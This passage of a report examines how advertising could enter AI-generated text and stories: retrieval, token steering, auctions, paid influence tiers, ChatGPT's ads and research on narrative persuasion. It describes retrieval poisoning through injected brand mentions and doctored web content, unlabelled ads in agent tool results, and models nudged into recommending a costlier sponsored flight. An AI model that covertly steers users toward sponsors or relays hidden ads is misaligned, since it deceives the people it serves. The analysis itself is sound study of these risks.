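To test whether software could do that, Xu and colleagues had a model answer seven prompts, including one for creative writing, and marked 31 places where an ad could go. They asked 36 people in China to rate how well ten kinds of ad would fit in each place. Comparing embeddings predicted the average rating poorly, with a correlation of about 0.3, where 1 is perfect agreement. Asking a strong language model to judge the fit did much better, with a correlation of about 0.66. Its ratings were closer to the group's average than those of 29 of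 the 36 people. The participants were all highly educated, and seven prompts is a small sample.

This is the safest of the methods, but it cannot produce product placement in the ordinary sense, because it would leave the detective story intact and put a Harbour Coffee ad between two paragraphs. To put the cup in the detective's hand, software has to change a sentence of the story, as Zhang and colleagues' PILA module changes sentences in chatbot answers. The platform can then no longer check the wording in advance.

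### Retrieving paid material before writing

Many chatbots look up documents relevant to a question and add them to the prompt before the model answers. This technique, retrieval-augmented generation, makes answers more reliable because the model can draw on the documents as well as its training. An advertising system can look up ads in the same way. Hajiaghayi and colleagues use this technique in their segment auction, in which the winner's material goes into the prompt and the model writes the next stretch of text around it.

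Unlike with a standing hidden instruction, the sponsor can change from one passage to the next, and the model may receive a whole description as well as a name. If Harbour Coffee's material says that its shops have blue awnings and stay open until midnight, the informant can wait under a blue awning at a quarter to twelve. The arrangement also takes little computation to run. *LERA* (2026), a later proposal for ad auctions in chatbots, points out that holding the auction before the writing starts keeps it separate from the computationally heavy work of generating text.

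How much ads harm the quality of the text depends on how much freedom the model has in placing them. Hajiaghayi and colleagues asked a model for books similar to *To Kill a Mockingbird* and had it write three sentences, each with its own ad. In one run, an invented company called BrainChips won the ad slot in the first sentence, and the model recommended *The Help* for the "complex social issues that users of BrainChips technology tackle every day". When the model received three ads at once and could decide where to put them, it answered the question in the first sentence and spread the ads over the other two.

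Across 500 runs with four invented advertisers, the freer arrangement produced text slightly closer in meaning to an answer without ads (a similarity of 0.715 against 0.700). Few readers could detect that difference, but the arrangement brought in about a third less revenue because its pricing rule charged the winning advertisers less. Closeness in meaning is also a crude measure, since a story can keep its plot and still lose its tone.

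Paid retrieval can also affect the text in ways that readers would struggle to see. Qiu and Mei point out that retrieval determines what information the model has to work with. If a sponsor pays to have its documents chosen, the answer can favour that sponsor and still look like the result of an ordinary search. To detect this, an auditor would need the platform's index or ranking scores, which outsiders rarely get.

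### Changing the probabilities as the model writes

AdSteer, published in November 2026, works on the model's choice of each token. A language model gives every possible next token a probability. AdSteer raises the probability of tokens that continue a sponsor's keyword and leaves the model itself unchanged. In simplified form:

new probability ∝ old probability × e^b

Here b is the strength of the push, and a b of 0 leaves the probabilities unchanged. After the push, the software rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. If the model gives a token a 10% chance and b is 2, the chance rises to about 45%.

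Deciding when to push is harder, because the first word of a brand name can also appear in ordinary text. A story set in a port, for example, will often use "harbour" without referring to Harbour Coffee. AdSteer does nothing until the model writes a token that begins one of its keywords, then waits for one more token. If "Coffee" follows "Harbour" and the keyword is longer, such as "Harbour Coffee Night Roast", AdSteer starts to push the remaining tokens. If the next word is "wall", it doesn't intervene. A small neural network sets the strength of the push at each step and how fast it fades. The push ends when the keyword is complete, the text departs from it, or the push becomes too weak.

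So AdSteer completes mentions that the model has already begun. This protects the text, but a model that wasn't trained on text about Harbour Coffee would seldom begin to mention it, so the app would probably have to introduce the brand another way, such as in the prompt. AdSteer also needs access to the model's probabilities as the model generates text, which makes it most practical for a company that runs its own model.

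Lin and colleagues tested AdSteer on the GEM-Bench questions, again with a language model as the judge. Its best version scored 82.0 overall on the humanities questions, against 75.6 for the best rival method. The scores were 74.1 and 72.0 for ordinary chatbot requests, and 77.6 and 59.2 for product searches. AdSteer used about 22% fewer tokens than the methods that rewrite a finished answer. Compared with simple insertion, it used more than twice as many tokens on the humanities questions and over six times as many on product searches.

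Lin and colleagues report an average gain of 14%, using the best of several versions of AdSteer for each set of questions. A single version throughout would still have gained about 13%, so this matters little. The bigger weaknesses are that no people rated the answers and only ten questions cover the humanities. Lin and colleagues conclude that advertising no longer comes at the expense of quality, but they compared AdSteer with other ways of advertising, not with answers that had no ads.

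Another problem with these scores is that a high score for naturalness partly measures how well the ad is hidden. In one answer about how politicians misuse statistics, AdSteer's sponsor, the polling site FiveThirtyEight, appeared in a list of further reading with Oxford University Press and the Brookings Institution. Lin and colleagues present this as a success because the ad follows the logic of the answer, but the ad is also very hard to distinguish from the other items in the list.

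### Setting the price

Most of these proposals adapt the second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the minimum bid needed to beat the runner-up. A bidder's bid determines whether it wins but not what it pays, so it has no reason to bid anything other than what winning is worth to it.

In the segment auction, the software multiplies each advertiser's score by a separate random number before ranking the results. The advertiser with the highest result wins and pays, for each click, the smallest bid that would still have won with the same random numbers. If Harbour Coffee draws 1.5, the bank draws 2 and the umbrella maker draws 1, their scores become 1.8, 1.2 and 0.5, so Harbour Coffee wins. A bid of 1.2 ÷ (0.6 × 1.5), or about 1.33, would have matched the bank's score, so Harbour Coffee pays 1.33 a click instead of the 2 it bid.

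Averaged over all possible random numbers, Harbour Coffee would pay about 0.76 a click in the auctions it wins. Without the random numbers, it would win every time and pay 1.00, the bid at which its score equals the bank's 0.6. The random numbers lower its average price because it tends to win when its own number is high or its rivals' numbers are low.

Charging advertisers per click suits a chatbot's answer, where the brand comes with a link. A product in a story gives the reader nothing to click on unless the app turns words into links, as Land Rover's sponsored thriller did. AdSteer instead charges for the mention, and only if the complete keyword appears. Its auction multiplies the bid by a weight for the type of keyword and by the probability that the model would have written the keyword's first token anyway. The weight is 3 for a brand name and 1 for a general category such as "electronics".

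The probability is meant to stop a rich but irrelevant advertiser from winning. It would also favour famous brands, because a model is more likely to start writing a name that appeared often in its training data. Since the probability covers only the first token of the name, a company called Harbour Coffee would have an advantage in any story about a port, where the model is already likely to write "harbour".

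Xu and colleagues charge each winner for the loss it causes the others, a rule known as the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism. In their example, a chatbot's travel advice has room for two ads. An electronics shop bids 20, but electronics fit travel advice so badly that its ad is worth only 5 in one of the gaps. A travel company with a lower total bid can win that gap if its ad is worth more than 5 there, and it then pays 5, the value the shop loses. A 2020 laptop took about 1.25 seconds to work out the winners and prices for 100,000 simulated advertisers and 100 possible gaps, so the calculation would not delay a reader for long.

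The most ambitious proposal makes choosing, writing and pricing a single step. Dütting, Mirrokni and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanism Design for Large Language Models*, describe a token auction in which each advertiser supplies its own language model and one bid. At every token, each advertiser's model gives its preferred probabilities, and the auction takes an average weighted by the bids:

probability of a token = sum of (bid × that advertiser's probability for the token) ÷ sum of bids

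Suppose the detective is about to order, and the next token will be either "Harbour" or "tea". Harbour Coffee bids 2, and its model gives "Harbour" a 90% chance. A tea company bids 1, and its model gives "Harbour" a 10% chance. The auction gives "Harbour" a (2 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.1) ÷ 3, or about 63%, chance. It draws a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process for the next one.

Harbour Coffee pays only if its bid changed the result from "tea" to "Harbour". It pays nothing if the result is "tea", or if the draw would have given "Harbour" without a bid. Otherwise, it pays the lowest bid that would have given "Harbour" on that draw. If that lowest bid is 1, Harbour Coffee pays 1 even though it bid 2.

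Dütting and colleagues intended this method for space already set aside for commercial content, such as the dialogue of a character in a video or game. They tried it with two invented advertisers in Hawaii, an airline and a resort. As one company's share of the bids rose, the text shifted smoothly from promoting the other company to promoting that one, with a joint ad for a flight and a stay in between.

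The weakness of auctioning text token by token is that an advertiser wants a whole sentence. *Truthful Aggregation of LLMs with an Application to Online Advertising* (2024) gives the example of a travel company that wins every token of an ad for cheap flights to Hawaii up to the words "book via", then loses the next one, which should have been its name, and so pays for text that introduces a rival. *Online Advertisements with LLMs* (2023) adds that the auction needs every advertiser's preferences at each token, which takes far more communication than one bid on a finished text.

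Newer methods are meant to give the reader's request more weight. *Token-Level Advertising* (2026) starts from the platform's own ad-free model and lets advertisers respond to the text as it is generated, so their chances to advertise depend on what the model has written so far. But PILA's developers consider most of the auction proposals too theoretical to use for writing ads. A story app starting now would more likely sell placements at a fixed price and add them through a hidden instruction to the model.

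### Four kinds of influence

All of these methods are mainly ways to get a particular product into the text. A sponsor could also pay for changes that never mention it. Qiu and Mei sort paid influence into four tiers (product mentions, framing, redirection and preference shaping) and measure all of them in the same way:

influence = P(product | paid change, reader, situation) − P(product | no paid change, reader, situation)

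A payment's influence is the change it makes in the probability that the system recommends the product or that the user selects it. Suppose a model puts Harbour Coffee into 1% of its port stories when nobody pays and into 60% when the company does. The payment's influence on the text is 59 percentage points. If a famous rival would have appeared in 40% of the stories anyway, paying to reach the same 60% would add only 20 points.

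Applying the formula requires knowing what the model would have written without the payment. The app can find out by generating the same story many times with the sponsor and many times without, but outsiders usually cannot. Even the unpaid version may favor certain brands because of the model's training data, and Qiu and Mei acknowledge that this bias is hard to separate from paid framing.

In a product mention, the story names the brand, for example by having a detective warm her hands on a Harbour Coffee cup. Software can search for the name and a label can point to it, but the reader doesn't know which café, if any, would have been in the scene without the payment.

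Framing presents a type of product favourably without naming a brand. For example, a detective might solve cases over coffee while the suspect's tea goes cold. A company with a large share of the coffee market would gain from this. Suppose a reader has a 30% chance of choosing the company's brand after a story that features coffee and a 5% chance after one that doesn't. If payment raises the share of stories that feature coffee from 20% to 60%, the reader's overall chance of choosing the brand rises from 10% to 20%.

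Qiu and Mei expect trade associations and dominant companies to buy framing, much as American milk producers paid for the "Got Milk?" campaign. They found no standard way to price it, and suggest a retainer for each topic. AdSteer already comes close to this, because it puts a commercial value on general words such as "electronics". In an experiment Qiu and Mei cite, a language model wrote articles that kept to the facts but varied in emphasis, and the differences shifted readers' attitudes to a policy.

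**Redirection.** The brand pays to influence what the reader does next. For example, a chapter ends as the detective walks into the rain, and the app offers a map of cafés that are still open, with Harbour Coffee at the top. The story may contain no advertising, and the offer may be useful, so it is difficult to say whether the app is helping the reader or selling to them. The closest existing payment model would be a fee for each completed purchase, but someone would have to show that the reader wouldn't have bought the coffee anyway.

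Redirection is stronger when software acts for the user. An assistant that books travel has to choose which booking service to search, and the user may never see the ones it left out.

**Preference shaping** spreads persuasion across many stories. Suppose a reader asks for a story every night for a year, and in most of them somebody is kind to the hero in a coffee shop. No single story contains anything objectionable, but by the end of the year the reader may see coffee shops as friendlier places. Qiu and Mei suggest that sponsors would pay for this as they pay for long-term brand advertising on television, and would use surveys to check whether opinions had changed. Detecting it would mean following the same readers for months.

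Qiu and Mei found little direct evidence that companies use AI-generated stories to promote brands. Their case rests on experiments in which conversations with language models changed people's political attitudes or reduced their belief in conspiracy theories. These experiments show that language models can persuade people, but not that a coffee company could do so with stories. The research on smoking in films is probably a closer comparison, because it also concerned exposure that built up over years.

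### Sellers who pay the platform nothing

A company can also try to influence generated text without a deal. Many AI systems search the web before they answer, so a seller can change what they find. Some of this is ordinary marketing, like the work companies put into ranking well on search engines. Qiu and Mei cite research in which adding quotations, citations and statistics to a web page made it up to about 40% more visible in AI answers. They also describe a test of manipulation, in which doctored web content made Microsoft's Bing 2.5 times as likely to recommend a particular camera.

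Passing mentions in web articles can be enough to get a brand into AI-generated answers. Kriplani (2026), in *Characterizing Adversarial GEO via Implicit Brand Injection*, used software to add one mention of an invented brand to each of 1,000 ordinary web articles. The mentions contained no praise, no link and no instruction to the AI system. When AI systems drew on these articles to answer questions that did not name the brand, it appeared in 62.7% of the answers in the most favourable conditions.

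That figure is closer to an upper limit than a forecast. The test collection held only the 1,000 articles, while a real search engine selects from billions of pages, and the highest figures came from questions written to match a particular article. Kriplani also assumed that the altered article was already in the collection. But the brands were invented, so the models could not have learned them in training, and the mentions must have come from the articles.

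A story app that never searches the web would be much less exposed, though its model will have learned from web pages during training. If an app does search, perhaps to get the streets of a real port right, a mention of Harbour Coffee in a local history article could end up in the detective story without any payment to the company behind the app. Qiu and Mei treat this as a security matter for the platform, whereas paid influence calls for disclosure. The company would have no contract with Harbour Coffee to show a regulator, and might not know that the brand had appeared in the story.

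## Where generated text and advertising meet today

The large AI companies that sell advertising mostly keep ads separate from the text they generate. As of December 2026, an advertiser such as Harbour Coffee can buy a box below a chatbot's answer, but none of the main assistants openly sells a place in the answer itself. Ads are less separate in the tools that AI systems use to search and shop, where several hundred small services already put paid links in their results.

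### Advertising in ChatGPT

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had once called the combination of ads and AI "unsettling" (*Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?*, 2026). The ads appear on the free plan and on Go, which cost $8 a month at the time of Fortune's (2026) report. According to OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT*, Plus, Pro and business plans carry no ads, and neither do accounts that OpenAI believes belong to under-18s. Free users can switch ads off, but they then get fewer messages and may lose tools such as image generation.

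OpenAI (2026) announced ad pilots in Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and by June the ads had reached Britain. Euronews' *ChatGPT to start showing ads across Europe next week* (2026) reported that ads would start for millions of users in Europe on 24 August, and that nobody yet knew how regulators would treat ads in chatbots. The initial European version did not include personalised ads. OpenAI also began showing ads to people who hadn't logged in, which AdExchanger's *ChatGPT Ads Have Begun Showing Up For Logged-Out Users* linked to advertisers' complaints that they could not spend as much as they wanted.

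An ad in ChatGPT appears below the answer and consists of the advertiser's name and logo, a headline, a short description, a picture and a link. In June, OpenAI changed the original label, "Sponsored", to "Ad", according to MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads To Compete With Google Maps* (2026). *OpenAI is testing more ads in ChatGPT* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported a trial of display ads in October. OpenAI is also testing a set of pictures from one advertiser that appears while ChatGPT makes an image and disappears when the image is ready.

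OpenAI says that ads run on separate systems from the chat model and that advertisers cannot shape, rank or alter the answers. ChatGPT has no access to an ad unless the user presses a button to ask about it. If that is right, a model writing the next chapter of a detective story has no information about which company's ad appeared below the previous one.

According to *Ads in ChatGPT: The Basics*, OpenAI's guide for advertisers, advertisers write "context hints" describing the conversations in which their product might be relevant, and set the most they will pay for a click or a thousand views. OpenAI suggests starting at $3 to $5 a click. It then picks the winning ad in an auction that takes relevance into account. Harbour Coffee could write a hint about detective stories, and its ad might appear beneath one, but it could not pay to have its coffee included in the story.

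ChatGPT chooses ads mainly based on the current conversation. If personalisation is on, it can also use past chats, saved memories about the user and how the user has responded to earlier ads. OpenAI says the information used to show ads "stays within ChatGPT" and that advertisers see only totals, such as the number of clicks.

Advertisers can bring in their own information, though. The news site 404 Media bought ads to test the system, and Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Ads Can Target Users by Email, Phone Number and Android ID* (2026) summarises what it found. An advertiser can upload email addresses, phone numbers or Android advertising identifiers, and OpenAI checks which of them belong to ChatGPT users. The advertiser can aim ads at those people if the list has at least 25,000 entries. It can use a shorter list only to exclude people. OpenAI replied that it usually deletes the files within 24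 hours and that advertisers cannot see who matched. The minimum makes it hard to target one person, but a coffee chain with a loyalty card could easily meet it.

OpenAI does not accept political advertising and says it keeps ads away from conversations about personal health, mental health or politics. Southern (2026), in *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*, counted four changes between March and August to OpenAI's rules on what advertisers may sell. Some health and financial companies can now advertise if they meet OpenAI's criteria, but not beside a user's own health questions.

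### What outsiders have found in the ads

*The Beginning of ChatGPT Ads*, a large independent study published in August, supports OpenAI's account of where the ads appear. It used a "sock puppet audit", in which researchers create fake accounts that behave like different kinds of people and compare what each account sees. Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa (2026) discussed the results in *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT*, written for the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, in October.

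Communicate Online's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them* describes a study in which researchers built 91 accounts to represent people from neighbourhoods with different incomes and racial make-ups. They used 335 prompts in more than 127,000 conversations and collected 3,602 ads from 191 advertisers. Retailers and companies in the information sector accounted for about 57% of the ads. Most ads promoted a company rather than a particular product, and all the ads were clearly separate from the answers.

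Accounts from poorer neighbourhoods were more likely to see ads. Each extra $1,000 of median household income multiplied the odds of an ad by 0.98, so an account from a neighbourhood where median income was $50,000 higher would have about 36% of the odds (0.98^50). The researchers found no significant link with race, but warned that their sample was too small to settle the matter. They could not explain the income pattern. Advertisers might have preferred poorer areas, or the accounts might have held different conversations.

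How often people see ads depends heavily on what they ask. The audit found about one ad for every 35 conversations. Robinson (2026), in *ChatGPT Shows an Ad in 1 in 8 Responses*, reviewed more than 400,000 responses for the marketing company Evertune and found ads in about 13% of them. Of its 12 categories, prompts about games had the lowest rate, at 6.7%. Search Engine Land, a trade publication, reported a study in which ads appeared on 26% of commercial prompts. Story requests are probably more like prompts about games than shopping queries, so fiction is unlikely to attract many ads under the present system.

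The ads can also be poorly matched to the questions. In the study that Search Engine Land reported, a question about dating apps produced an ad for a clothing retailer, and one about newspaper subscriptions produced an ad for an electricity supplier. Only 3.63% of the advertisers were also cited as a source in the answer. We would expect a low figure if payment had no effect on the answers, but it could also arise because most advertisers had no page worth citing. It also doesn't rule out subtler help, such as a more favorable description of the advertiser's type of product.

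### The other assistants

Google sold ads around AI-written text before OpenAI did. In May 2025 it extended them to the desktop version of AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, and by December to eleven more countries, according to *Just Ask for a Table* (2026). Qiu and Mei compared the companies' published positions in May 2026.

| Service | Paid advertising | What the company says |
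|---|---|---|
| Google AI Overviews | Yes | Ads can appear above, below and, in some countries, within the summary |
| Microsoft Copilot | Yes | Ads appear below the answer, with a line explaining their connection to the conversation |
| Meta AI | None disclosed in the chat | Conversations with the assistant may help choose ads elsewhere on Meta's platforms |
| Perplexity | None in its product listings | Users can buy products directly, but advertisers cannot pay to appear in related products |
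| Claude (Anthropic) | No | No ads beside conversations, no influence by advertisers and no unsolicited product placements |

Google comes closest to putting ads inside generated text, since a sponsored unit can appear in the middle of a summary. The unit has its own label and comes from an advertiser's existing campaign, so it doesn't change the sentences around it. In January 2026, two days before OpenAI announced a test of ads, Google said it had no current plans for ads in its Gemini chatbot.

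Meta's policy shows that a chatbot can help advertisers without containing ads. Someone who asks Meta AI for stories about sailing might later see ads for sailing holidays elsewhere on Meta's platforms.

Anthropic's promise is the only one in the table that mentions product placement by name. It covers only "unsolicited" placement, so a user can still ask Claude for a story set in a real café. Claude's stories may also include brands that nobody has paid for.

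### Paid links in the tools that AI systems use

The main assistants still disclose no auction for places inside generated text, as Qiu and Mei found in May, but a November survey shows a messier market around them. *Ads for Agents* (Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) examines the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for AI agents to call outside services. A shopping agent, for example, can request a list of products from a shop-comparison service, and the model writes its answer from that list.

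If a service includes a paid product in a list it sends to the model, the ad reaches the model before it reaches the user. The model processes a label such as "Sponsored" as ordinary text and may leave it out of its answer. The result falls between a separate ad unit and an embedded ad. The model may name the brand even though nobody has paid the AI company or written the brand into the answer.

Pouryousef and colleagues confirmed 173 advertising networks that target AI agents and chat apps. They conclude that such networks already sell placements in tool results and model answers. Of the 173, 107 operate only in chat apps and agent software. Judging by names such as ChatWait, TokenWait and IdlePay, many of these seem to sell ads shown while a user waits for a reply.

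The researchers then contacted 332,130 addresses to look for ads. Of the 101,363 that answered without a password, 579 (0.57%) showed signs of advertising. When the researchers sent test queries, 226 services returned ads. The advertising networks played little part in the ads on most of these services. On about half, the operator had added the ads itself, usually as affiliate links, which pay a commission when somebody buys something through them.

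Many of the ads changed when the query had a different subject or expressed an intention to buy. Labelling was usually poor and did not vary with the query. Only 9.3% of 6,499 ads carried an explicit sponsored label, and about 65% of the links hid their destination. An agent therefore often cannot identify an item as an ad or disclose this to the user.

These figures are a lower limit, because the survey could not cover services that require a login. They are also weak evidence about fiction, since the tools mostly answer practical requests. Pouryousef and colleagues examined only the text that the model receives, so nobody yet knows how often these ads appear in its answers. If a story app used such a tool to look up cafés in a real port, it could pick up an advertised one without its developers noticing.

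### Services that write stories

People generate a great deal of fiction, although a small group accounts for most of it. In *AI Fiction in the Wild* (June 2026), Neel Gupta, Maria Antoniak and Melanie Walsh examined 573,453 English conversations with ChatGPT models from April 2023 to May 2024. They used a language model to identify the conversations in which somebody requested fiction, and found that 34% involved fiction, under a broad definition that included role-play and erotica. When they checked the model against 300 conversations they had marked themselves, 97% of those it marked as fiction were fiction, and it found 94% of the fiction conversations.

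The Allen Institute for AI collected the conversations by offering free access to the models on Hugging Face, a site for AI developers, to users who agreed that it could publish what they typed. Users didn't need an account, which may have attracted people who wanted to write things they would not have put under their own names. About 27% of the fiction was sexually explicit.

When the researchers counted only one conversation per user, the share of fiction fell from 34% to 7.1%. About 2% of the fiction users produced more than 80% of the fiction conversations. The dataset covered roughly 10,000 people, so that 2% was at most about 200 people, who averaged nearly 800 conversations each. The researchers call some of them "infinite story demanders", who repeatedly ask for the same story or a close variation, sometimes for months. One user had more than 30 conversations about Meredith Lexington,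 a news editor who travels back to the 1990s to stop her parents' forced marriage.

These habits would make story apps an odd place to advertise. A sponsor that paid for each mention would spend most of its money on a few people, who might see the same product hundreds of times. That would be wasteful for a company that wants new customers, but it would suit one that wants to shape preferences slowly, as Qiu and Mei describe. Much of the explicit fiction would be off limits to ordinary brands, and OpenAI says it places ads only near chats that are safe and appropriate.

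Inkitt, a self-publishing and media company, plans to use AI to customise stories for individual readers. It earns most of its income from readers who pay for fiction in its Galatea app. Google's Gemini Storybook, a feature of the Gemini app, turns a prompt into a ten-page illustrated book for children or adults. Google earns money from the app through subscriptions.

Character.AI, where users talk to invented characters or to versions of existing ones, made money from subscriptions and from ads in its free service. It had more than 20 million monthly users, over half of them from the generations born since the late 1990s, and investors once valued it at over $1 billion. It announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, after facing lawsuits over the deaths of underage users, according to Futurism's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. A buyer won the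 platform with a bid of just over $32 million, subject to court approval. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (December 2026), the company said that the sale would include adults' data but not under-18s' accounts or data. A record of the stories an adult user has asked for could therefore pass to a new owner that makes money differently.

Each of these companies has charged readers or sold space outside the story.

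### Brands added to finished video

Video companies have gone further because they could build on product placement. Software can find an empty table or blank wall in a finished scene, track it as the camera moves, match the lighting and add a packet or a poster. The actors never saw the product, and a streaming service could show a different brand in each country.

Amazon announced a trial of this kind of placement for its streaming services in 2022. In China, Tencent had already signed up the British company Mirriad to add brands to programmes on its video service. Rembrand, an American start-up, developed a similar service for videos by online creators. Netflix announced a more cautious plan in May 2025. It proposed to use generative AI to give ads in commercial breaks and on the pause screen the look of its own programmes, without changing any scenes in the programmes themselves.

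Even the more ambitious systems for adding products to existing scenes are easier to control than a story written on request. Someone can check the added product in the scene, and the plot and dialogue stay the same. The method is closer to inserting an approved ad into finished text than to asking a model to write a brand into a plot.

### Whether embedded ads will follow

The first reason to think they will is financial. OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (November 2026). Its ads were bringing in revenue at a rate of about $100 million a year within six weeks of launch. Coinlive, a cryptocurrency news site, reported that OpenAI was aiming for $2.5 billion of ad revenue in 2026 and $100 billion by 2030.

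ChatGPT's present ads may not earn advertisers enough to justify their price. Rijo (2026), in *ChatGPT ad visits earn shops $0.89 against $2.45 for Google search ads*, calculated that a ChatGPT click would have to cost about $0.26 to give advertisers the same return as Google. The one account whose price he knew had paid $1.72 per click. One account is very little evidence, but a shop that pays $1.72 for a visit that brings in $0.89 of sales loses money even before the cost of its stock. OpenAI can lower its prices, improve matching or introduce new kinds of ad.

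OpenAI has kept that last option open. Battelle (2026), in *First Look at OpenAI Ads*, quotes the company's plan to "evolve our advertising program to support additional formats, objectives and buying models". He expects the eventual system to make Instagram look tame. The New Republic's *AI Is Going to Revolutionize Advertising in the Worst Imaginable Way* makes a similar prediction, on the grounds that the best ad is one nobody recognises as an ad.

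Technical difficulty would not stop companies from tilting their models' answers towards sponsors. *Just Ask for a Table* revisits an experiment in which researchers nudged 23 leading models to favour a sponsor. Most recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative. *OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, points out that users cannot check whether a company has tilted its answers, so they have to rely on its word.

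Felix Simon, who studies AI and news at the Reuters Institute in Oxford, places chatbot ads on a scale from obvious to hidden. *Advertising was always going to come for AI chatbots* puts OpenAI's current ads at the obvious end. His example of the hidden end is a user who asks for a picture of a modern kitchen and gets one with a Lavazza coffee machine on the counter because Lavazza paid for the placement. Simon does not think this is the most likely outcome, because many countries already prohibit hidden advertising and users who discovered it might be furious and sue. He also notes that Perplexity has backed away from advertising altogether.

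Most consumers surveyed for Forrester's *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT* would tolerate ads in return for free access, but they disliked ads that blur the line between help and promotion. Anthropic has tried to profit from that dislike with a Super Bowl commercial about its refusal to carry ads.

OpenAI also has a financial reason to hold back. Its annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (December 2026), and its advertising target of $2.5 billion is about a twentieth of that. Most of the rest comes from people and companies that pay for answers they can trust, so a scandal over bought answers could cost far more than the ads brought in. This reason would weaken if advertising revenue ever approached $100 billion.

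A small story app has no such business to protect. If it has few subscribers, a sponsor's fee could be most of its income, and it may attract little attention from journalists or regulators. Operators who already put unlabelled affiliate links in tool results are in a similar position. Paid brands in generated fiction are therefore more likely to appear first in such services than in ChatGPT.

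## Whether stories written by AI for one reader persuade

A sponsor gains little from placing a brand in a generated story unless the story holds its reader's attention. Psychologists have studied for 25 years how absorption in a story changes what people believe, and have recently begun comparing stories by language models with stories by people. Short stories from the models of 2023 and 2024 did about as well as human ones, though some were slightly less absorbing. The evidence that a story persuades better when a model writes it for one reader is weaker. Nobody seems to have published an experiment that puts a paid brand in a model's story and measures what readers choose.

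### How stories change beliefs

The main explanation of how stories persuade is narrative transportation, a reader's absorption in a story. The psychologist Richard Gerrig compared it to a journey in which the traveller loses touch with parts of the world back home and returns slightly changed. Green and Brock (2000) built a theory on this comparison in *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, describing transportation as a state in which a reader's attention, feelings and mental images all focus on the events of the story.

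Transportation tends to reduce counterarguing, which means silently objecting to a message while taking it in. Green and Brock draw on research suggesting that people believe a statement by default and must make an effort to reject it. An absorbed reader is reluctant to stop and make that effort. If an advertisement claims that Harbour Coffee shops are friendly, readers can easily object that the company has an interest in saying so. A detective story can suggest the same thing without claiming it, by having a barista keep the shop open for a frightened witness.

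Green and Brock also suggest that a vivid story can feel like the reader's own experience, and direct experience strongly shapes attitudes. Readers become attached to characters too, and the characters' beliefs and experiences then influence them more.

The scale for measuring transportation has 15 statements, such as "I was mentally involved in the narrative while reading it", which readers rate from 1 to 7, so totals run from 15 to 105. The main test story, in which a psychiatric patient stabs a small girl to death in a shopping mall, scored about 74. A version of the same length, in which a clown's bubbles make the girl giggle and there is no murder, scored 62.

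In their first experiment, 97 students read the murder story. The more absorbed readers thought stabbings were more likely and liked the girl more than the less absorbed readers did. They were also keener to restrict psychiatric patients' freedom, though this difference fell just short of statistical significance. The story contained no arguments for any of these views. Students who listed their thoughts mostly wrote reactions such as "Horrifying", which researchers could not count as agreement or disagreement. Readers were equally absorbed whether the heading presented the story as journalism or fiction.

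These results could have arisen because people who already feared violence found the story more gripping. Green and Brock checked this with 50 students whose beliefs they had recorded five to nine weeks earlier, and those beliefs did not predict absorption. They got stronger evidence from a later experiment with 258 people. They used reading instructions to make some readers less absorbed, and those readers' beliefs also moved less toward the story's.

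Many other researchers have since found the same pattern. *Narrative Transportation* (Green and Appel, 2024) cites a meta-analysis of 76 articles in which people who were more absorbed in a story held beliefs and attitudes closer to the story's and behaved more in line with it. Another meta-analysis found that stories provoke less resistance than other messages, even when the intention to persuade is obvious. But a pooled comparison found that statistics changed beliefs and attitudes more than stories did, while stories had more effect on what people intended to do.

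Stories also make people pay less attention to arguments, which makes weak arguments more persuasive and strong ones less so. This would suit Harbour Coffee, which has few strong arguments to make because coffee chains are so similar.

Readers tend to adopt general claims from a story, such as that coffee sharpens a tired mind, more than details that belong to one setting. They also tend to believe a statement more if it changes what happens next in the story, an effect that lasted for two weeks in one experiment. This fits the evidence that a placed brand is more persuasive when it is connected to the plot. Sentimentality can make a story less persuasive, because people who find a story corny are less absorbed in it. A scene that lingers over the kindness of the Harbour Coffee staff, for example, might put readers off.

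### Comparing models with human writers

In *Can AI tell good stories*, Chu and Liu (2024) had ChatGPT, running on GPT-4, write its own versions of stories from earlier persuasion experiments, based on descriptions of them. They reported in the science magazine Discover that more than 2,000 people took part in their three experiments.

The model's stories often absorbed and persuaded readers as much as the human ones did. Neuroscience News' *AI-Written Stories Rated Lower Due to Bias, Not Quality* reports that readers argued less with the model's version in two experiments and about equally in the other. They were equally absorbed by both versions in two experiments and less absorbed by the model's in the other, though Chu concluded that "AI does not write like a master writer". Chu and Liu think that the model's logical, fluent prose makes its stories believable, while its lack of lived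 experience makes them less vivid.

In *I, ChatGPT*, Appel, Malecki and colleagues (2025) used many more stories, so one unusually good or bad story could not determine the result. They collected 100 stories from German students, who each had 50 minutes to write an entertaining story of up to 400 words on a topic such as a creative saleswoman. In September 2023 they gave the same 100 topics to ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5. Each of 380 readers read one of the 200 stories, and the researchers did not mention AI until the end of the survey.

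| Average rating, from 1 to 7 | Students' stories | ChatGPT's stories |
|---|---|---|
| Transportation | 4.90 | 4.65 |
| Enjoyment | 4.89 | 4.94 |
| Appreciation (whether the story was thought-provoking, for example) | 3.59 | 3.59 |
| Novelty | 3.99 | 4.08 |

Only the difference in transportation was statistically significant. The gap between the two averages was 0.21 times the typical spread of individual answers (d = 0.21), which counts as small.

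Pronouns accounted for most of the gap in how much the two sets of stories absorbed readers. "I", "me" and "my" made up 2.8% of the words in the students' stories but only 0.2% in ChatGPT's, and stories with more personal pronouns absorbed readers more. First-person narration lets readers follow the narrator's thoughts directly. A story app could ask its model for a first-person narrator, but Appel and colleagues did not test whether that would close the gap.

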